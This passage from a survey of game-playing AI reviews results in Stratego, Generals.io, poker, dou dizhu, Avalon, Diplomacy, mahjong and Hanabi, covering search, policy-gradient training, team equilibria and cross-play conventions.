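Search added 123 points, enough to win about two games in three against the version without it. Removing the tie to the trained strategy subtracted 485 points and made the program much worse than it was without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that without this tie, the search exploits quirks in its own network that other opponents don't share.

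The belief network matters less than one might expect, since search with the crude beliefs still appears to do better than no search, and its confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the full version. The exact gaps deserve some caution because Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo describes skill in Stratego imperfectly.

This search takes much less computation than re-solving because it updates only one decision. This also limits its benefits, because more computation gives better estimates of *q* but the program still makes only a single update. Sokota and colleagues suggest that the methods used for Fog of War chess might allow further improvement.

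### Generals.io: superhuman play without search

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Each player sees only their own cells and adjacent cells, plus a scoreboard with both players' total land and army size. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a common policy gradient method, which adjusts a network to make successful actions more likely, and it limits the size of each change. The program learned only from wins and losses against its current self, without human games, older opponents or rewards for intermediate goals. It did not search during play.

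Early in training, the network would almost never have found the opposing general on a full-size map, so the team first placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart. They increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 steps. For play, they used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, this averaged network was stronger than the current one at every test, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. They see this as similar to the reason CFR's average strategy helps, although the two averages are different.

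Over two months on the public ranking ladder, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other highest-rated player, by 32 to 18. If the program and shimatetsu were equally strong and the games were independent, the program would do at least this well about 3% of the time. Its record against Mithraaaa is much stronger evidence that it was the better player.

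The conditions were fairer than in AlphaStar's early StarCraft matches, because each side can give only one order per half-second turn. However, these were ordinary ladder games without prize money. The program's estimated lead also depends on how much weight the ratings give to recent games. In most of the team's recalculations, the program was very likely the strongest player on the ladder, but with the most weight on recent games, there was a 25% chance that another player's rating was equal or higher.

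### Do plain policy gradients now match specialised methods?

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) argues that policy gradients were never tested fairly in games with hidden information, because researchers expected them to fail and so had little reason to tune them carefully. The paper compares seven algorithms on five games: a version of liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have roughly 6 to 27 million information sets, but are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly.

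For each algorithm and game, the team tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times. This makes 200 runs for each of the 35 algorithm-game pairs, or 7,000 in total. The three general policy gradient methods, including PPO, had the lowest exploitability overall, beating the neural versions of CFR and fictitious play as well as DeepNash's learning method.

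Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. They tested only one neural version of CFR, stopped every run after 10 million steps, and used four games that are quite similar. Two members of the team had helped invent one of the winning methods. Most importantly, they compared neural networks that learn from sampled games, so the results are not evidence against ordinary CFR in games small enough to go through completely. The team used CFR to calculate near-equilibrium strategies for comparison.

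Calling the winning methods "plain" is also generous, because they all rewarded randomness more strongly than is usual outside games. Without such measures, the old problem of cycling remains. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), which studies takeover auctions, reports that the latest policy-gradient strategy circles the equilibrium and only the average strategy converges. *BluffJAX* (2026) compares algorithms on games with hidden information. Two standard learning methods did poorly there at the bidding game Goofspiel, probably because good play in it has to be random.

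Fan and Farina found another weakness in standard PPO. PPO estimates how good a move was from what happened afterwards, including the player's own later choices. Those choices become predictable in chess as the program improves, but they have to stay random in poker, so the estimates remain noisy even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. Fan and Farina instead averaged over the possible later choices, which reduced exploitability by more than 15% in three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues had used.

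The modified method also played no-limit hold'em well, the game for which researchers had developed DeepStack and Libratus. Without using search, it won 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. The result shows that a policy gradient method can compete with an established CFR-based program, though Fan and Farina say the win isn't decisive because the margin is less than twice the stated uncertainty.

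Long games with rare rewards may be a harder test. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, note that earlier comparisons hardly tested whether a program could discover long sequences of useful actions. They made simple card games harder by making players walk across a grid for each choice. Policy gradients did better with the same computing budget when some training games started from positions in recorded play. The Generals.io program needed similar help, and its training began with the generals close together.

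However, starting games from recorded positions can change what players should believe about hidden information, and so lead to the wrong equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the program which kind of start each game had.

The best evidence for specialised methods comes from search during play. Kubíček and Lisý trained a network to group similar hidden situations, so that a CFR-style search has to consider only a few groups. In large games, a program trained with DeepNash's method and given this search won up to 80% of games against the same program without it. In small games, the search also reduced exploitability. But they tested only games without chance events, and they compared their search with DeepNash's method, which Rudolph and colleagues' tuned policy gradients usually outperformed.

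Policy gradients with a reward for randomness now look like the better default for training in large games, because they are simpler and produced the strongest programs for both Stratego and Generals.io. CFR is still the better choice when a program can go through the whole game, because it has a proof of convergence. Search clearly improved Ataraxos, but its value is harder to judge overall because nobody has shown how much it would add to the Generals.io program.

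## What changes when there are three or more players?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent. A simple coin game shows how this guarantee fails with three players.

Ann, Bob and Carl each choose heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays one chip to each of the other two. The players' gains and losses always add up to zero.

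"Everyone plays heads" and "everyone plays tails" are both Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone becomes the odd one out and loses two chips. Suppose Ann works out the first equilibrium and plays heads, while Bob and Carl work out the second and play tails. All three are playing equilibrium strategies, but Ann loses two chips every round.

Ann could instead choose heads or tails with equal probability. If all three players do this, it is also an equilibrium, and Ann still averages zero if only one of the others changes strategy. But if Bob and Carl agree to both play heads, Ann is the odd one out half the time and loses ½ × 2 = 1 chip per round on average. If they secretly toss a coin to choose the side they both play, she loses this much whatever she does.

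With three or more players, strategies taken from separately computed equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. The PPAD results suggest that finding an equilibrium is also much harder than in two-player zero-sum games.

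### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm concluded that it was unclear what a poker program for more than two players should aim for. They chose the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals. Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Pluribus trained with a form of CFR in which six copies of the program played each other, starting from random play. Each iteration simulated one hand rather than going through the whole game, and updated the regrets for one player's decisions. The program also used abstraction, considering between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision.

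The early iterations are nearly random, so their regrets are misleading. In ordinary CFR, the first iteration has a weight of 1/*T* after *T* iterations. For the early part of training, Pluribus weighted each iteration by its number, which reduces the first one's share to 2/(*T*(*T* + 1)). After 1,000 iterations, that share is about one in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and renting that much computing would have cost about $144.

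The result, called the blueprint, is a rough strategy for the whole game. Pluribus uses it mainly in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the current situation.

DeepStack's values for every possible hand and Libratus's searches to the end of the hand both become too expensive with six players. Pluribus instead stops its search partway and lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand:

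- the blueprint
- the blueprint with more folding
- the blueprint with more calling
- the blueprint with more raising

These options make the search less likely to settle on a one-sided strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, because the simulated opponents can switch to whichever option does best against it. As in two-player poker, the search covers every hand Pluribus might hold, not just the hand it has.

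Brown and Sandholm tested the program in two formats and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. All 15 human players had won more than $1 million at poker.

| | Five humans, one Pluribus | One human, five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13 professionals, five at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Human incentives | $50,000 shared according to results | $2,000 each, plus $2,000 for the better result |
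| Pluribus's average win (big blinds per hand) | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Standard error | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| One-sided *p*-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Both results are statistically significant, but the margins are imprecise. In the first format, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.001 to 0.097 big blinds per hand. Against Ferguson alone, the program led by 0.025 with a standard error of 0.020, so that result is inconclusive.

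The first format is the more natural test because the program played at a table of humans with different styles. But it shows only that Pluribus won money from the group, which a player can do by beating the weakest members. The results were too noisy to rank the individual humans.

In the second format, the five copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately cooperate, since they didn't know who their opponents were and never adapted. But they all followed the same strategy, and the human didn't. As the coin game shows, being the only player with a different approach can be a disadvantage in itself.

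Brown and Sandholm call Pluribus superhuman but do not claim to have solved the game. With more than two players, CFR's average strategies need not approach an equilibrium, and even an exact equilibrium wouldn't protect a player against the other five. CFR still guarantees that, over long training, each copy of the program does about as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. This guarantee is little help in predicting results against new opponents, so the claim that Pluribus is superhuman depends on its matches. They support the claim, but less firmly than Libratus's 120,000 hands supported the one for two-player poker. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown described the result as the "final milestone" in poker.

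### Dou dizhu: partners who cannot talk

In dou dizhu, the landlord starts with more cards than either peasant. The landlord wins by running out of cards first, and both peasants win if either of them does so. The peasants can't discuss their plans, so they have to cooperate through the cards they play. For instance, a peasant may lead a low single card so that a partner with one card left can play that last card and win.

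The game is also difficult because it has 27,472 legal combinations of cards, and a single hand can contain hundreds of them. A careless play can break up a combination that the player needs later.

DeltaDou, a 2019 program, reached the level of top human players after more than two months of training. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler method. The program plays complete games against itself and records the final result for every play it made. It then trains a network to predict the result from the situation and the proposed play, and chooses the play with the highest prediction, except for occasional random plays during training. The network receives the cards in each play as input, so what it learns about three kings with a spare 3 also helps it judge three jacks with a spare 3.

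DouZero overtook DeltaDou after ten days of training on one server with four graphics processors, and ranked first among 344 programs on the Botzone website. It always picks the play it rates highest, whereas an equilibrium strategy often has to randomise. A well-informed opponent might therefore be able to infer DouZero's cards from its plays. Zha and colleagues could not measure this weakness because computing exploitability is infeasible in a game this large.

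The next leading program, PerfectDou, came out in 2022. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its approach as "Perfect-Training-Imperfect-Execution". During training, the part that evaluates positions has access to every player's cards, but the part that chooses plays gets only the information a real player would have.

Sokota and colleagues then applied the methods behind Ataraxos to dou dizhu. Their version beat PerfectDou by 0.199 ± 0.015 points per game over 10,000 duplicated deals, and DouZero by 0.350 ± 0.016 (± standard error). In a duplicated deal, the programs play the same cards twice, swapping sides for the second game. Ataraxos averaged 0.855 points as the peasants against PerfectDou's landlord, while PerfectDou averaged 0.456 as the peasants against Ataraxos's landlord. Half the difference between these averages is the overall margin of about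 0.199 points.

Without search, the network beat PerfectDou by 0.152 ± 0.004. Fan and Farina report the same margin for their dou dizhu program. Both also worked on Ataraxos, so the two results probably come from the same network and are not independent confirmation.

Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the peasants, but the evidence is mixed. Against DouZero, search added 0.126 points for the peasants and almost nothing for the landlord, which fits their suggestion. Against PerfectDou, it added 0.044 for the peasants and 0.051 for the landlord, and both gains are close to the margin of error.

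These comparisons also assign the roles, whereas in a real game the players bid to become the landlord. *AlphaDou* (2024) criticises earlier programs for mostly ignoring the bidding or doing it at random. Assigning the roles in advance probably explains why the peasants came out ahead in every pairing that Sokota and colleagues tested, since a landlord who didn't choose the role will often have a poor hand.

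Ataraxos is the strongest published dou dizhu program in these tests, but it has played only other programs. It may well be superhuman, since DouZero beat a program that was about as good as top humans. But the Go attacks showed that A beating B and B beating C doesn't guarantee that A beats C.

### What is the best a team can do?

A Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for a team. Suppose two partners earn ten points if both choose red, one point if both choose blue, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing blue is an equilibrium because neither partner gains by switching alone, but they would earn ten times as many points if both chose red.

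Researchers therefore use equilibrium concepts that treat the team's result as a whole. The main ones differ in how much the partners can coordinate:

- In a *team-maxmin equilibrium* (TME), the partners agree on their strategies beforehand but make their random choices separately. They choose the strategies that do best against an opponent who knows them.
- In a TME with correlation, or *TMECor*, they can also share random choices before the game, such as the result of a secret coin toss.
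- In a TME with communication, or *TMECom*, they can talk privately during play as well.

In the coin game, suppose Bob and Carl are a team against Ann. If they choose separately, the most they can guarantee themselves is 0. If they share a coin toss before each round that Ann can't see, they can guarantee one chip per round between them. The order of commitment matters only without the shared toss. In that case, if Ann has to reveal her strategy first, Bob and Carl can both pick the side she plays less often and win at least one chip on average.

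*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) calls this difference a duality gap, meaning that a team game without shared randomness may have no single value that both sides can secure. TMECor removes the gap because a team that shares its random choices can be treated as one player. According to *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020), TMECor solutions are interchangeable, as equilibria are in two-player zero-sum games.

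This makes TMECor the closest counterpart to a two-player solution, but it is hard to compute. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) proved that computing it is FNP-hard with just two teammates, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) found that, under standard assumptions, games between two teams are harder still, and that TME is harder to compute than TMECor in those games.

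An ordinary Nash equilibrium is easier to approximate when a team faces one opponent. But *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that the worst such equilibrium can be far from the best the team could achieve.

Teams avoid the problem if their members have the same goal and can communicate freely. Brown and Sandholm therefore count Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, as a two-player game. The peasants in dou dizhu are also teammates, but they can't communicate freely.

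### Avalon: teams that do not know their members

In hidden-role games, such as the popular *The Resistance: Avalon*, some players don't know who is on their team. In a game of Avalon with five or six players, two are secretly evil and know each other, while the rest are good and generally don't know who is who. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes a group for a mission and everyone votes on the proposal. An evil player in the group can make the mission fail, and the good team needs three successes.

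*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for such games and computes it for several versions of Avalon. The definition splits each person into two imaginary players, one who acts if the person is good and one who acts if the person is evil. The good players form one team and the evil players another, and the solution is the good team's best strategy against evil players who know that strategy.

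The good team has to commit to a strategy first. If the evil team committed first, the good players could agree on a password that the evil players didn't know and announce it at the start, which would reveal everyone's role.

The computation relies on an imaginary mediator who is always on the good team:

1. Every good player privately tells the mediator what they have seen. Evil players may lie, but only in ways that a good player's report could plausibly match.
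2. The mediator recommends an action to everyone, and the good players follow the advice.
3. The game now has only two sides that make real choices, the mediator and the evil team, so standard methods for two-player zero-sum games can solve it.
4. If more than half the players are good, they can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol, which lets them compute its advice together without revealing their information.

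Avalon-specific shortcuts reduced the game tree from about 10⁵⁶ positions to 10⁸ or fewer. A variant of CFR then came within 0.001 of equilibrium in under ten minutes on the largest version, and linear programming gave exact values. The table shows how often the good team wins when both sides play perfectly:

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
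| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | not solved |

Merlin is on the good team and knows which players are evil, except for any Mordred. The evil team also wins if it correctly guesses Merlin's identity at the end of the game. The first two rows match values that Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018, which is a useful check on the method.

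These are exact solutions to a game that differs from the one people usually play. They assume that any two players can exchange private messages, while people at a table usually talk in the open and can't run cryptographic protocols in their heads. Private messages can make a large difference to how often a team wins. In one game, five players each pick 0 or 1, one of them is a hidden enemy, and the other four win only if all five picks match. Carminati and colleagues show that the four win one game in 16 with public discussion alone, but one in six with private messages. If everyone knew who the enemy was and the other four could share a secret coin toss, they would win half the time. Without private messages, computing the value of such games is also NP-hard in general.

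### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances, so a program's results depend heavily on how the others expect it to behave. Gray and colleagues' top-2% result and DORA's poor play with seven players both came from the version without negotiation.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues responded to DORA's weakness by keeping the strategy of their own program, Diplodocus, close to human play. They trained it through self-play, with a penalty for moves that were unlikely according to a model of human players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating. Both had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

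Meta's program Cicero added negotiation in 2022. One part predicted what the other players would do and chose a plan, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. According to Meta's paper, Cicero played 40 anonymous games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share for seven players would be about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong human-level play, but the league was not a championship, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program.

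Cicero's score also doesn't show how much its messages helped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and humans. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was poor at persuasion and deception, so most of its advantage seems to have come from its moves. Researchers have since tried general-purpose language models at Diplomacy.

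### Mahjong and Big 2

In mahjong, four players compete individually and most of the tiles are hidden. By 2020, Microsoft's program Suphx was rated above 99.99% of ranked human players on the Japanese website Tenhou. The rating is good evidence of elite play against the site's usual opponents, but it doesn't show how Suphx would do against champions who had time to study it.

Big 2, a four-player game in which the first to get rid of all their cards wins, has had much less attention. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained programs on a laptop for 7 to 13 hours each. The best program, trained using PPO with a reward for randomness, won 43.5% of 1,000 games against three copies of a rule-based program, where 25% would be an equal share. Without that reward, PPO won 37.1%, and a method similar to DouZero's won 32.5%. Each figure comes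 from a single training run, and Patwa didn't test the programs against humans, so the study is more useful for comparing training methods than for judging how well the programs play.

### Which meaning of "solved" fits which game?

When every player competes individually, a program can still guarantee itself a minimum result by playing as if all the others had teamed up against it. In the coin game, this minimum is a loss of one chip per round. Researchers could call a strategy that guarantees this minimum a solution, but it would be a poor guide to ordinary play, where opponents rarely cooperate so well. Even in a game of perfect information, a position may have no single value, because a player who can no longer win may decide which of the others does.

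| Type of game | Strongest claim that makes sense | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Every player for themselves (six-player poker, mahjong, Big 2) | superhuman against stated opponents | claimed for poker; elite play in mahjong |
| Fixed teams (dou dizhu) | essentially solved, if partners agree on strategies and shared random choices beforehand | best program known, but no measure of exploitability |
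| Hidden teams (Avalon) | solved under stated rules for communication and commitment | exact values for several versions with five or six players |
| Shifting alliances (Diplomacy) | superhuman within a stated group of players | top results without negotiation; top 10% of a league with it |

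## What would it mean to solve a cooperative game?

When all players share one score, a natural definition of perfect play is the joint strategy with the highest average score, since there is no opponent to exploit its weaknesses. But a joint strategy only works if every player follows it, so a player who knows the best one may still do badly with a partner who doesn't. In Hanabi, programs that play with copies of themselves now come close to the maximum score, but how to play well with unfamiliar partners, especially people, is much less settled.

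### The rules of Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Each player holds five cards in a two- or three-player game and four in a larger one. Players see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn a player chooses one of three actions:

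- *Hint.* The player spends one of the team's eight information tokens and points out every card of one colour, or of one rank, in a teammate's hand. At least one card must match.
- *Discard.* The player throws away a card, which recovers a token.
- *Play.* If the card is the next one needed on its stack, it stays there. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

After a discard or a play, the player draws a new card. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life (which makes the score zero), or when everyone has had one more turn after somebody draws the last card.

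In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. This is too few to tell the players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams have to communicate more than the literal content of their hints.

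### Why a hint carries more than its literal meaning

Suppose Ann tells Bob that one of his cards is red. She hasn't told him its rank, but she had only a few hints to give, so he can ask why she used one on this card. If the red stack is empty, the most likely reason is that the card is a red 1 and he should play it.

Bard and colleagues describe a more elaborate move called the finesse. Suppose the red stack is empty, Carl holds a red 2, and Bob has just drawn a red 1 that he can't see. Ann points out Carl's 2. Carl will probably assume it is playable, but playing it now would lose the team a life. Bob, who plays before Carl, can see that the red 2 isn't playable yet. Ann's hint makes sense only if Bob has the red 1, so he plays his newest card. Carl then plays the 2, and the team has played two cards using one token.

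*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much people rely on such inferences. For each card played, the researchers calculated the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. For example, if eight unseen cards fit the hints about a card and three are playable, the probability is 5/8. Based on these probabilities, 31.4% of plays should have failed in 425 two-player games between people on the website hanab.live, but only 5.3% did. Even for cards that no hint had pointed out, players failed 22.3% of the time instead of the expected 68.5%.

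The players on hanab.live have a published set of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference. The logs also can't rule out other signals, such as chat or the time a partner took to move.

### The best joint strategy exists, but nobody knows it

Hanabi has finitely many situations and finitely many actions in each, so the players have finitely many joint strategies that don't use chance. Each strategy has an average score over all possible deals, and at least one has the highest average. Unlike in poker, choosing at random can't improve on that average, because a random mixture of strategies scores a weighted average of their scores.

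A counterpart to a weak solution would therefore be a joint strategy together with a proof that no other has a higher average score. Trying every strategy is impractical, since planning for teams with separate information is NEXP-complete in general. Showing that a strategy is a Nash equilibrium doesn't prove it is the best one, because in one Hanabi equilibrium nobody gives meaningful hints and everybody ignores the hints they receive.

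The highest possible average is below 25 because some deals can't produce a perfect score. For example, suppose all three red 1s are at the bottom of the deck in a two-player game. When a player draws the first of them, two cards remain. Every play draws a card while the deck lasts, so the team can make two more plays before the deck is empty and then one final play each, which is one fewer than the five plays the red stack needs. The probability that the last three cards are the three 1s of some colour is 5/19,600, or about 1 in 3,900.

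Such deals are so rare that they lower the ceiling by less than a thousandth of a point. Other deals are also impossible to win, and some may be winnable only by players who can see their own cards, so the true ceiling is lower still, by an unknown amount.

An average score in Hanabi is better evidence of how close a program is to optimal play than a winning record in Stratego, where the program may have weaknesses that no opponent has found yet. A fixed Hanabi team has no opponent, so its average over a large sample of random deals is a good estimate of its true average. No other strategy could beat that true average by more than its distance from 25, the maximum score.

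### An agreed code for five players

A team can score almost perfectly without reasoning about why a partner gave a hint. The method comes from puzzles in which each person sees everyone else's hat and must guess the colour of their own.

In a reduced version, five players hold two cards each. They agree beforehand on a rule that recommends one of four actions based on a player's hand and the stacks: 0 for "play the left card", 1 for "play the right card", 2 for "discard the left card" and 3 for "discard the right card". They also number the four players who can receive a hint from Ann, with Bob as 0, Carl as 1, Dee as 2 and Eve as 3.

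Ann can see the other four hands. Suppose the rule recommends action 0 for Bob, 3 for Carl, 1 for Dee and 2 for Eve. These add up to 6, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Ann therefore gives a hint to Dee, who is number 2. It doesn't matter what the hint is.

Each of the others can see every relevant hand except their own. They add up the recommendations they can see, subtract the total from 2, and add 4 until the result is between 0 and 3:

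| Player | Sum of the other three recommendations | 2 minus the sum | Own recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | −4 | 0: play the left card |
| Carl | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 | 3: discard the right card |
| Dee | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | −3 | 1: play the right card |
| Eve | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | −2 | 2: discard the left card |

One hint has given each of four players a separate instruction. In the real five-player game, each hand has four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations. Ann also has eight possible signals, because she can choose any of four recipients and either a colour or a rank. A full program needs further rules, for instance to stop two players from playing the same card.

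HatBot, a program that uses this code, averaged 22.56 points in Bard and colleagues' tests. Another program, WTFWThat, uses a similar code to convey what the cards are instead of what to do with them. It averaged 24.89 with five players and scored 25 in 91.5% of games. With two players it averaged only 19.45, probably because each hint then informs only one player instead of several.

The code works only if the players have agreed on it. If Ann gave an ordinary hint that Bob's left card is red, players using the code would misread it as four meaningless instructions.

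### Scores from 2019 to Ataraxos

In 2019, learning programs were well behind the best hand-coded ones. Bard and colleagues trained a program called ACHA for 20 billion game steps, and it scored lower than hand-coded rules at every team size. Many training runs got stuck with poor conventions, and about a third of 50 independent two-player runs stayed below 15 points. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) did better with two players by explicitly tracking what everyone could infer from each action.

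Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later reached much higher scores using ordinary PPO with a larger reward for randomness (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025). The table gives average scores for teams that trained together, with the share of perfect games in brackets where known.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
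| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (under 0.1%) |
| WTFWThat (hand-coded) | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |
| ACHA | 22.73 (15.1%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 16.80 (0%) |
| BAD | 23.92 (58.6%) | – | – | – |
| PPO with more randomness | 24.49 | 24.66 | 24.55 | 23.73 |
| Ataraxos, no search | 24.454 (69.6%) | 24.612 (77.6%) | 24.466 (68.5%) | 23.485 (26.8%) |
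| Ataraxos, everyone searches | 24.654 (77.5%) | 24.863 (89.9%) | 24.852 (88.4%) | 24.410 (58.1%) |

Ataraxos searches in Hanabi much as it does in Stratego, except that its belief network predicts the player's own cards and its 10,000 simulations run to the end of the game.

Scores rise as more players search. In five-player games, the average is 23.485 with no searchers, 24.008 with one, 24.213 with two, 24.340 with three, 24.393 with four and 24.410 with five. The gain from the fifth searcher is within the margin of error. The improvement wasn't guaranteed, because each searcher simulates partners who follow the trained network, but partners who search may choose different moves.

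Search also explains why Ataraxos outscores Forkel and colleagues' programs in games with three or more players. Without search, Ataraxos scores slightly lower than those programs.

Sokota and colleagues call their results state of the art for every team size, but they compared them only with an earlier search method for two players and with Forkel and colleagues' programs for three to five. WTFWThat's 2019 score with five players is almost half a point higher than Ataraxos's, and the two are nearly level with four. Ataraxos is clearly ahead of the programs in the table with two or three players. With five, its advantage is having learned to play without a code designed by people.

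None of these programs has essentially solved Hanabi by the standard used for limit hold'em. The two-player version of Ataraxos averages 24.654 points, 0.346 below the maximum of 25, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If a perfect team could average nearly 25, the difference would be detectable after roughly a dozen games. The best possible average may be much closer to 24.654, but nobody has proved this.

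There is also no good test of whether these teams are superhuman. Bard and colleagues warn that people often abandon online games once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records, and that human players pick up information from eye movements and hesitation. The human pairs in Fukushima and colleagues' sample averaged 18.5 points, but the sample included ordinary players as well as experts. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) used 80,699 logged games as a human baseline, mainly to assess language models, which scored at about the lower quartile of human results. A fair comparison would need established expert teams to play many complete games under controlled conditions.

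### Why conventions fail with new partners

The second standard is how well a program plays with partners it didn't train with. Researchers usually test this by cross-play, in which each player on the team comes from a separate training run.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can send Bob one of two signals, "on" or "off", without losing points. She can also give up 3 points to show him the pet, or end the game and win 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the pet, winning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game and wins 1 point.

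Two players who train together can agree that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, and earn 10 points every time. Another pair may learn the opposite code, which works just as well. If Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, he always guesses wrong and they lose 10 points. When players from many independently trained pairs are mixed, half the new partnerships have matching codes, so the average score is 0. If Alice instead gives up 3 points to show her partner the pet, she earns 10 − 3 = 7 points with any sensible partner.

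In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so one program might use a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and another might use blue. Bard and colleagues found that one version of ACHA used colour hints to mark a card for discarding, while another used them to show which card to play. Versions that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves did far worse with each other, and some pairs scored almost nothing.

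### Training for compatibility

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a program with partners whose labels have been randomly swapped. In the pet game, Bob's "on" and "off" are reversed half the time during training. Using a code then scores ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average, while showing the pet still scores 7, so the program learns to show the pet.

The method requires researchers to know which labels are interchangeable. It may also leave several incompatible solutions. For example, two teams might avoid arbitrary colour codes but still disagree about whether a hint refers to the newest card or the oldest.

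Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, changes how a program interprets earlier actions. At the first level, the program assumes that those actions were all random, so it learns little from a hint beyond the hint's literal content. When planning ahead, it still assumes that its partner will follow the strategy it is learning. In the pet game, Bob would learn nothing from a random signal, so Alice shows him the pet. At the second level, the program assumes that earlier actions came from a first-level player, at the third level from a second-level player, and so on. Conventions can therefore develop, but always from the same starting point.

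Fukushima and colleagues measured this progression in Hanabi. The first-level program chose plays with a literal failure probability of 7.8% and failed 6.3% of the time. At the fifth level, the literal probability was 24.1%, but the program failed only 2.4% of the time. It made plays that looked riskier because it could infer more from its partner's choices.

Forkel and colleagues found that a simpler change works even better. PPO usually includes a small reward for randomness. They increased this reward, then removed the randomness after training by always choosing the most probable action. The larger reward discourages a program from committing early to an arbitrary code, so separate runs tend to learn the same strategy.

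Each cell below gives the average score with training partners, followed by the score in cross-play:

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, small reward for randomness | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| PPO, larger reward, same network | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| PPO, larger reward, different network | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
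| Off-belief learning (2021) | 24.10 / 23.76 | 23.38 / 23.02 | – | – |
| Off-belief learning (Forkel and colleagues' version) | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |

In the four-player game, the first change raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10 and lowered the original team's score by only a quarter of a point. High self-play scores in Hanabi therefore don't require incompatible conventions.

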